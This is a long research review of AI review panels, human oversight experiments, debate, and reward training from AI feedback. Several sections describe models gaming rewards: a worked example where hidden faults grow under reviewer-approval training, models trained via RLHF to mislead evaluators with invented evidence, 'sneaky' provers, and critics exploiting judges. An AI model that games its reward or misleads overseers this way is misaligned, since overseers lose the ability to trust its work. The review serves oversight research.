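Reviewers on a panel can work separately, or read one another's critiques and revise their own. Through discussion they can correct mistakes, but they can also repeat them. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a panel that judged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They discussed each claim for two rounds before a fixed set of rules combined their verdicts.

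The second round added little. Ji measured how far each agent's second argument differed in meaning from everything the panel had already written, and the median difference was only 0.068, where 0 means nothing new. The agent that spoke first also tended to pull the others towards its role's usual answer. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% when only the speaking order changed, though the effect was smaller on the other five sets of claims.

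Discussion sometimes helped. On one set, agents that could read the full earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it. The agents were also overconfident, and were right only about 58% of the time when they reported at least 90% confidence.

Ji then had an AI model study the panel's failures and rewrite the role instructions. One new version of the skeptic's instructions raised accuracy by five or six percentage points, but the gain was not clearly significant given how many versions he had tried. The panel got 49 of the 120 test claims wrong under every version. Because all three agents used the same model and the same evidence, this is the most direct evidence so far of a shared blind spot that new role instructions don't remove.

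More distinctive roles may still make reviewers' mistakes somewhat less alike. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) tested personas on judging how similar two stories are, and found that errors had a correlation of 0.39 among more distinctive personas, compared with 0.46 among less distinctive ones. However, the distinctive personas were less accurate individually, and majority votes of the two groups were almost equally accurate, at about 75% and 76%.

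Giving reviewers different information may vary their reviews more than assigning them roles does, though varied reviews are not necessarily correct. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes an AI review system that searches the literature and follows slightly different paths each time. Its reviews of the same manuscript scored 0.31 for variety on the study's scale, compared with at most 0.25 for other AI systems and 0.43 for human committees.

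AI reviewers may also give way when someone argues back. Sahu and colleagues had an AI agent reply to the reviewers on behalf of each paper's authors. After reading the replies, the reviewers predicted the conference's decisions less accurately, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. Asking reviewers to write their critiques before they see anyone else's, as Wu did, at least preserves their first opinions.

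Separate reviewers have a weakness too, because their findings help only if someone acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) cites an experiment on 4,181 mathematics problems that compared a team with a dedicated reviewer to a group of equal agents that discussed their answers openly. The dedicated reviewer was more precise (0.861 against 0.644), but its team solved fewer problems because useful critiques were less likely to change the answer.

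### Merging the findings

A panel's critiques have to become one list, and the method can decide whether the roles were worth having. Wu's software groups similar comments and then ranks the groups:

score = number of reviewers who raised the point × (average severity + highest severity) / 2

A minor comment has a severity of 1, a moderate one 2 and a major one 3. Suppose four reviewers of the clinic report say that a chart is unclear and call the problem minor. That point scores 4 × 1 = 4. If only the clinic expert mentions that all the reminder clinics are in the town centre, and calls this a major problem, that point scores 1 × 3 = 3 and appears lower on the list.

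The ranking worked fairly well on Wu's papers. Of the human reviewers' points that the panel also found, 56% were in the top ten groups, compared with 28% for ten groups picked at random. But at least half of all the groups were each raised by only one reviewer. Keeping only points raised by several reviewers would have discarded most of the variety the roles were supposed to provide.

Voting makes more sense for repeated general reviews, where every reviewer had a chance to notice the same fault. If only the security reviewer looked for security holes, the other reviewers' silence is weak evidence about whether a hole it reported is real. A developer who assigns each reviewer a separate subject therefore loses much of the confirmation that agreement could provide.

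The metareviewer in ReviewerToo checked each claim against the work instead of counting votes. It matched 81.8% of the conference's decisions, compared with 75.1% for a majority vote. Its results varied widely with the set of reviews it was given, and extra reviews can evidently make a merged verdict worse. It matched 74.8% of decisions when given only the three best reviewer types, but 61.2% when given a somewhat larger set that included those three.

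The right rule also depends on how common faults are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. Liu estimated the harm from both kinds of error for documents in which only 2% of the checked items are faulty. Requiring two of three general reviews to agree led to the least harm until a missed fault was roughly 15 to 55 times as harmful as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that, it was better to act on any flag. The divided team was never the best arrangement at the ratios he tried.

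## Experiments with human overseers who lack expertise

Someone has to decide which of a panel's findings to believe, whichever rule the panel uses to merge them. Researchers have studied a simplified version of this task by giving people questions from fields they don't know, showing them a model's answer or argument, and counting how often they reach the right answer.

These counts need a baseline. In open consultancy, the overseer sees the model's own answer and its argument for that answer. An overseer who accepts every answer is right as often as the model, with almost no effort, so a more elaborate procedure is only worth using if it does better than that. Many earlier experiments used an easier comparison, in which researchers told the model which answer to defend. That answer was wrong half the time, so an overseer who always trusted the model scored only 50%. A procedure could score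 well above 50% and still do worse than asking the model for its own answer.

### Advice on how to check an answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used open consultancy as its baseline. The study recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated which of two possible answers was right, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

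GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. Half of the participants also received six suggestions, written by GPT-4, about what to look up to check its answer. This resembles AI review in which the same model writes and reviews the output, except that the participants received questions to investigate, not critiques.

The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and participants without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was designed to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit. But the other measures, if anything, point towards a small harm. Participants with suggestions believed GPT-4's wrong answers just as readily as the others did, and were more hesitant about its right ones. This harm appeared only among the first 67 participants, not the remaining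 39.

Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it would have scored 75%. The participants showed some discernment, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but not enough to make 16 hours of research more accurate than no research.

Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experts chose 39% of them, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Each of the 12 questions had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way to recognise it. If two of six suggestions are useful and a participant has time to follow two, picking at random gives her a 40% chance of missing both.

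### How research raised trust in wrong answers

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them than after first reading them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two biases would combine here, because participants first took a belief from the machine and then looked for information about it.

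The participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Many participants found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and counted this as support. One of them, who hadn't understood the legal question, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another looked up each suggestion, saw that the results agreed with GPT-4's answer, and took this as a sign that the answer was right.

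Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose an overseer is 75% sure of an answer, and that 20 minutes of research would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become more confident:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 83%

Even an overseer who makes no mistakes will be too confident in the wrong answers she fails to expose. But her confidence should drop to zero for the 40% she does expose, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so the participants must often have treated weak or irrelevant findings as support for those answers.

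It is easy to accept a wrong answer when most of the statements in it are true. An analysis of whether a court would admit hearsay might describe five rules correctly and misapply a sixth. Someone who checks the rules one by one will find five described correctly, which can make the wrong conclusion seem sound.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from seeing the AI's answer first, because no group researched the questions without it. People with no legal training might have made mistakes on their own. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a group that does its research before seeing the answer.

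### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

These results were less encouraging than those of an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that it had helped to cross-examine the model, for example by asking it for specific facts.

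Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a different pattern. On questions of factual knowledge, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

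This makes cross-examination a less likely explanation for the good results. It doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues propose that participants did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the others.

Deferring to a model on the questions one can't answer can easily look like successful oversight. Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each. A person knows the answers to 20 and would guess the rest, so she scores about 60 alone. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers her 20 and defers on the other 80, she scores 20 + 80 × 0.75 = 80. That is higher than either would score alone, as one would expect if she were catching the model's mistakes, but she has caught none of its 20 mistakes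 on the questions she didn't know.

In general, if she knows a share k of the answers and the model has the same accuracy m on those questions as on the rest, the pair scores k + (1 − k) × m. She adds k × (1 − m) to the model's score, which is five percentage points here. With a model that is 95% accurate, she adds only one point, and if the model already answers correctly every question she can, she adds nothing. The remaining errors are then all on questions where she has no opinion of her own. A team could therefore seem to have a working method of oversight when tested with a weak model, and lose it when the model improved, even if the team kept working in the same way.

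The explanation covers only part of the original results. Bowman and colleagues also used questions about stories that participants had no time to read, so nobody could rely on knowing the answer. On those questions, Recchia and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and conversation length.

The strategy also stays useful longer for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Models soon surpass the manager's general medical or legal knowledge, but even a more capable model would lack information about how her clinics number their appointments unless somebody supplied it.

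### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment meant to make this strategy useless. They gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, hard enough that participants alone were right only 55% of the time. Participants then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically finishing a question in about seven minutes. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

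Participants received the questioning techniques that had seemed useful in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, but after the conversation they were still less accurate (71%) than the model alone (75%). Telling some of them about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference.

The conversations did expose some errors. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. The other 12 were mostly mistaken entries or cases where the participant had learned nothing useful.

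But the model had got the other 576 questions right, and the overall score implies that participants finished with the right answer to only about 82% of those. They corrected 72 wrong answers and lost roughly 100 right ones. GPT-5.5 also did more harm than good when it reviewed Claude's mostly sound programs.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the model's answer was wrong, those who had read the arguments were clearly more often right. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall, so the arguments seem to have made them more sceptical in general. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison for wrong answers in advance, so that finding is tentative and would need another experiment to confirm it.

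These results come from simple procedures and old models, the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would probably suggest better checks. It would also be right more often, which raises the score that an overseer has to beat, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, especially if its training had made wrong answers more convincing. Recchia and colleagues say that little can be learned from their results about better procedures, such as debates with several turns. But at the time, they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any procedure had beaten open consultancy.

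### Debate before human judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters see a text that was hidden from the judge, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant assigned to argue one side. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that in this setting, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and found that when no text was hidden, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

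*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reports a larger study with no hidden text. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates, with three turns of at most 100 words for each side. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

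Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In another group, each participant questioned a single consultant that defended an assigned statement. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but the final score is not high. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise could come from people abandoning poor first answers. If all 92 people had guessed at random, they would have had about a 9% chance of getting at least 53 right. Another group strengthens the case for debate. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, although that rise alone was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across both groups, people were right 61.3% of the time. Those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up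 only slightly more than a quarter of the total.

That further group then discussed the question with one another, which left their accuracy unchanged (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Combining separate answers did better. When Carro and colleagues formed groups afterwards and weighted each member's vote by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8%. On this evidence, an organisation with several non-expert overseers should collect their votes before they meet.

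### Why AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues also had weaker AI models judge the debates. These are some of the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

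Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The most likely reason for the difference is that the larger models already knew the facts. Most people lacked information that a debate can supply, but a model that starts at 85% or 93% accuracy has little left to learn and can still reason its way to a wrong answer. Gemma, a very small model, may have been too weak to follow the arguments.

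The researchers instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, to make them more like the misinformed people. Claude Sonnet 4 then got only 13.1% right before the debate and 8.1% after it. But the researchers also told the judge to revise its view if the reasons were strong enough, so its failure to do so may reflect how it weighs conflicting instructions rather than how it weighs evidence.

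Discussion made panels of AI judges more accurate only when their members differed. When seven judges running on various models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the different models may not explain all of the improvement.

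An AI judge can defer as completely as a person can. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The strong models discussed each question and could change their minds before a weak model, acting as judge, gave the final answer. The judge's answers were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 64.6% for always taking the better strong model's answer. When the strong models reached agreement, the weak judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it contributed almost nothing.

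### What debate changed and what it left open

The people in the debate study improved, while those who researched GPT-4's answers did no better than GPT-4. One difference is that the debate readers never learned which side the model favoured, so they had no machine opinion to confirm. They also had an opponent to look for objections, while participants who researched the law alone had to find their own in a subject they didn't understand. This explanation fits the better results on wrong answers among the people who read GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides.

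The two studies also compared debate with different baselines. Debate outperformed a consultant who had to defend an assigned statement, which was false half the time. Carro and colleagues didn't test open consultancy, but the table allows a rough guess at the result. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before it read anything, so a person who asked it directly and believed the answer would have done far better than one who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model.

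That comparison is a little unfair to debate, which is meant for cases where nobody can trust the model's own answer. A model that intends to mislead would give a misleading answer in open consultancy, but in a debate its opponent has a reason to expose the deception. But for an ordinary overseer who wants help with a model that is usually right, other methods still need to do better than deferring to the model.

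The questions also differed. Carro and colleagues asked about facts, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight, and no domain experts checked their statements. The legal questions required people to apply rules to a case, which is closer to judging the clinic report. A panel of reviewers gives the manager less help than a debate would, because no agent answers the critiques.

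### Teachers who could disagree with the AI

People who know the subject should find it easier to reject bad AI criticism. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 experienced teachers and a panel of three AI agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. One agent looks for factual and visual problems, another scores the content, and a third plays a student in the video's intended audience. A single call to the same model had the same average error as the panel.

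The teachers first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals, and kept 26 of these that a viewer could check from the video. They told the teachers that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

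The teachers disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%), which suggests that overseers may have trouble recognizing false alarms.

The teachers seldom changed their own scores, whether or not they noticed an error. They revised 21% of them where the AI's score was wrong and 17% where it was right. Where the AI's score had a planted error, only 17% of their revisions went in the wrong direction. Scoring the videos first probably protected them, since they already had a considered opinion to compare with the AI's. But they also ignored much of its good advice.

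With the AI's unaltered scores, the teachers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against reference scores set without those comments. The study also had no group that scored the videos twice without the AI, so practice could explain some of the gain.

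The 12 teachers were experts on teaching, but they lacked the expertise to catch a biology error in one of the videos. The narrator said that DNA replicates in prophase I of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it actually replicates before meiosis begins. The AI caught the mistake. All 12 teachers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it.

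### More technical, but no more accurate

An overseer who uses AI criticism also has to explain her decision to other people. In *Diptych*, Zhong, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how AI analysis changes the way people express their judgements. They asked 12 musicians to compare two recordings by ear and write down the differences, as a producer does when comparing a new track with a commercial one. The musicians then used Diptych, a program that measures features such as loudness and tempo and has a language model interpret them, and reconsidered what they had written. Two expert listeners rated each judgement without knowing whether it came from before or after the musicians used the program.

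Both experts fully supported 24 of 38 judgements before the musicians used the program, and 23 of the same 38 afterwards. The later judgements were often longer and more technical, mentioning stereo width, transients and beats per minute where the musician had first noted a plain impression. Among the 35 judgements with complete ratings, the musicians' confidence rose for 15 and fell for three. Both experts fully supported only seven of those 15 both before and after. One musician's confidence that a song changed key rose from 75 to 96, although neither expert fully agreed.

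Assigning roles to GPT-4o mini similarly added specialist terms to its answers without making them more accurate. Here the person picked up the terms from the model. If the manager tells her board that the analysis "violates the independence assumption", she will sound as though she has understood the statistician's critique. The board cannot tell whether she has, and she may not be able to tell either.

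The program did help the musicians notice more. Seven of the 12 added ten new judgements between them, and both experts at least partly supported nine of these. All 12 said they were clearer about what to do next. Most found the time markers useful. These showed them where to listen and left them to decide what they heard. The written interpretations were less reliable, and one described a singer in an instrumental track. The musician who reported this error had also given the program its highest usability score.

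The study had 12 musicians and no comparison group, so it can't show that the program caused the change in wording. Zhong and colleagues judged that change by reading, without a formal count. The musicians weren't novices, and some had more than ten years of experience. Complete beginners might gain more from being told where to listen, or be less able to notice when the feedback refers to a singer who isn't there.

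### Experts and non-experts compared

The figures from two of these experiments allow a rough comparison between people with and without relevant knowledge:

| | Non-experts talking to GPT-3.5 | Teachers checking AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's view when it was wrong | 38% | 44% |
| Rejected the AI's view when it was right | about 18% | 10% |
| Difference | about 20 points | 34 points |

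A person who tossed a coin would reject half of the good AI output and half of the bad, so the difference between the two rejection rates would be zero. By this measure, the teachers were better than the non-experts at telling good output from bad, mainly because they rejected less of the good. But the two groups had very different tasks. The non-experts had to choose an answer, while the teachers only had to say that they disagreed with a score, which had been altered by a wide margin. The teachers' advantage could shrink or grow if both groups did the same task.

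Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combination typically did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques fit the first pattern, since they removed invented problems and lost few real bugs. The people who talked to GPT-3.5 fit the second.

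In the main experiment on GPT-4's answers, participants who reported some medical or legal experience were not clearly more accurate than other participants. This is weak evidence about real expertise, because the analysis averaged over all 48 questions and a nurse would have had an advantage only on the surgical ones.

None of these experiments gave the same critiques to experts and non-experts, and none asked a non-expert to sort a panel's list into real faults and false alarms. Researchers could do both with little new equipment. They could take programs or analyses with known errors, collect one set of critiques, and show it to people who can judge the work unaided and to people who can't. The baseline would be the score of an overseer who accepts every critique.

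## Training experiments: rewarding a model for passing review

A developer can also use a reviewer's verdicts to train the author model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If an AI reviewer supplies the scores, training favours whatever the reviewer approves, which includes both sound work and work with faults that the reviewer misses.

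### What happens when approval is the reward

Suppose a developer trains an author model on analyses like the clinic report. At first, 60% of its drafts are sound, 30% have an obvious fault and 10% have a hidden one, such as deleting rows with blank outcomes. The reviewer approves 90% of the sound drafts, 30% of those with obvious faults and 99% of those with hidden faults. It approves drafts with hidden faults slightly more often than sound ones because deleting those rows makes a report look cleaner. A sound report has to state that the missing outcomes could change the result, and the reviewer sometimes objects to that.

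In each round, the model writes many drafts and the reviewer approves some of them. The developer then trains the model until its new drafts have the same mix of faults as the approved ones. Of the first 1,000 drafts, the reviewer approves 540 sound ones, 90 with obvious faults and 99 with hidden faults. Since 540 of these 729 approved drafts are sound, 74% of the drafts in the next round are sound.

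| Rounds of training | Sound | Obvious fault | Hidden fault | Approved by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 73% |
| 1 | 74% | 12% | 14% | 84% |
| 3 | 81% | 1% | 18% | 91% |
| 10 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 93% |
| 20 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 95% |

Training helps at first because the reviewer is good at catching obvious faults. Once these are almost gone, further training mainly increases hidden faults, because the reviewer slightly prefers drafts that contain them. After 20 rounds, more than half of the drafts are faulty, although the reviewer is as good as it was at the start. Researchers call this reward hacking. A developer who sees only the approval rate has no reason to stop after round three.

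Without this preference, the reviewer would approve hidden faults as often as sound work, and the share of sound drafts would level off at about 86% instead of falling.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that people can exploit a reviewer's mistakes without training anything, by picking the best-scoring of several drafts or by revising a prompt until scores improve. A little selection can still be worthwhile. In the example, a manager who requests new drafts until the reviewer approves one gets a sound report 74% of the time instead of 60%, though her chance of a hidden fault rises from 10% to 14%.

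### AI feedback in place of human labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI judgements for harmlessness.

The researchers began with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model answered each prompt, then criticised and revised its answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles. The researchers trained a new model on the revisions. They then had an AI model choose the less harmful of two answers to each prompt, and combined these choices with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to produce the reward for further training. People who compared the finished models found the one trained on AI feedback less harmful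 than one trained on human labels for harm.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Asking large models for a critique first worked barely better than asking them for a revision directly. An improvement after an AI review is therefore weak evidence that the critiques were right.

Too much training produced a mild form of reward hacking, in which some models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "valid, valued, and cared for". Choosing among 16 principles at random seemed to make the reward harder to exploit than using the same principle every time, although Bai and colleagues judged this by reading examples and did not measure it.

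### When people accept more wrong answers

The stock phrases in those replies are noticeable after reading a few. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for failures that people miss. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

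Live human ratings would have been too expensive to use as a reward, so the researchers imitated them. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

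| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's answers were hardly more often correct than before. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The model now supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed.

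A model trained on whether its answers were correct misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing in their experiment.

These results support the claim by Bowkis and colleagues that training on approval leaves the errors people miss. However, the models were small and dated from 2023 or early 2024, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The evaluators could all read the passages or program in Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether non-expert overseers would be easier to mislead.

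### Training for work that is easier to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its work harder to review. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

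The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly in the "helpful" role and for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly in the "sneaky" role. In the next round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the earlier misleading solutions.

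As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from a model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the large model's. When the verifier was as large as the model writing the solutions, it stopped becoming harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. This is possibly because a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. If the first explanation is right, training a model to satisfy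 a copy of itself would be particularly risky.

All of this required knowing the right answers. In a variant, the large model was rewarded only for the verifier's approval, but the verifier still learned from correct answers. Many of the large models learned to exploit their verifiers until their own solutions were rarely correct, though this usually took longer after each retraining. In a pilot test that the researchers say may have been flawed, people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions.

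Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax in the original experiment at about 20 percentage points (60% correct, compared with 80%). They tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", rewrites its solutions in a form a small verifier can check. In their tests with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. A faithful translator also preserves the solver's wrong answers.

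### Using debate to score answers

A critic might make the reward more accurate. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the judge assessed the same answers without a critic. The study did not train any model on the resulting scores.

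They scored the judges with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it once for recognising correct answers and once for recognising wrong ones, then averaged the two. A judge that approved everything when 70% of the answers were right would score only 41%.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (author / judge) | Change with a critic |
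|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |

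The last two changes could easily be due to chance. Simpler instructions for the judge halved the first gain, to 7.3 points, mainly because they improved the judge's performance without a critic.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges did not reject many more correct ones. This is especially valuable in training, because accepting a wrong answer makes similar answers more likely in future, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

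In the three successful pairings, but not in the other two, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. When the judges in the successful pairings reached a correct verdict, they had also almost always checked the answer themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking because the two always occurred together.

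Every critic ran on the same model as the author, yet three of them still helped. All five models were better at judging answers than at producing them, so same-model review can be useful. But when the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers, as one would expect if they share the author's blind spots.

### Training the author and the critic together

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used such verdicts to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed the same throughout. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

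When the author model was trained with only the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in the invented clinic example. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the author's accuracy didn't fall after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy is probably more useful than the extra two points, since a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

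However, the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a set limit of 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real problem. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take such precautions. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the author became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

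A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the answer's author reply to the critique made up for this. Such replies had made no measurable difference when Elasky and colleagues only scored answers. An exchange that rarely changes individual verdicts may therefore still be useful in training.

### Rewards that depend on an outside check

A small number of known answers can also prevent this kind of collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model with rewards based on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to stabilise training in this experiment.

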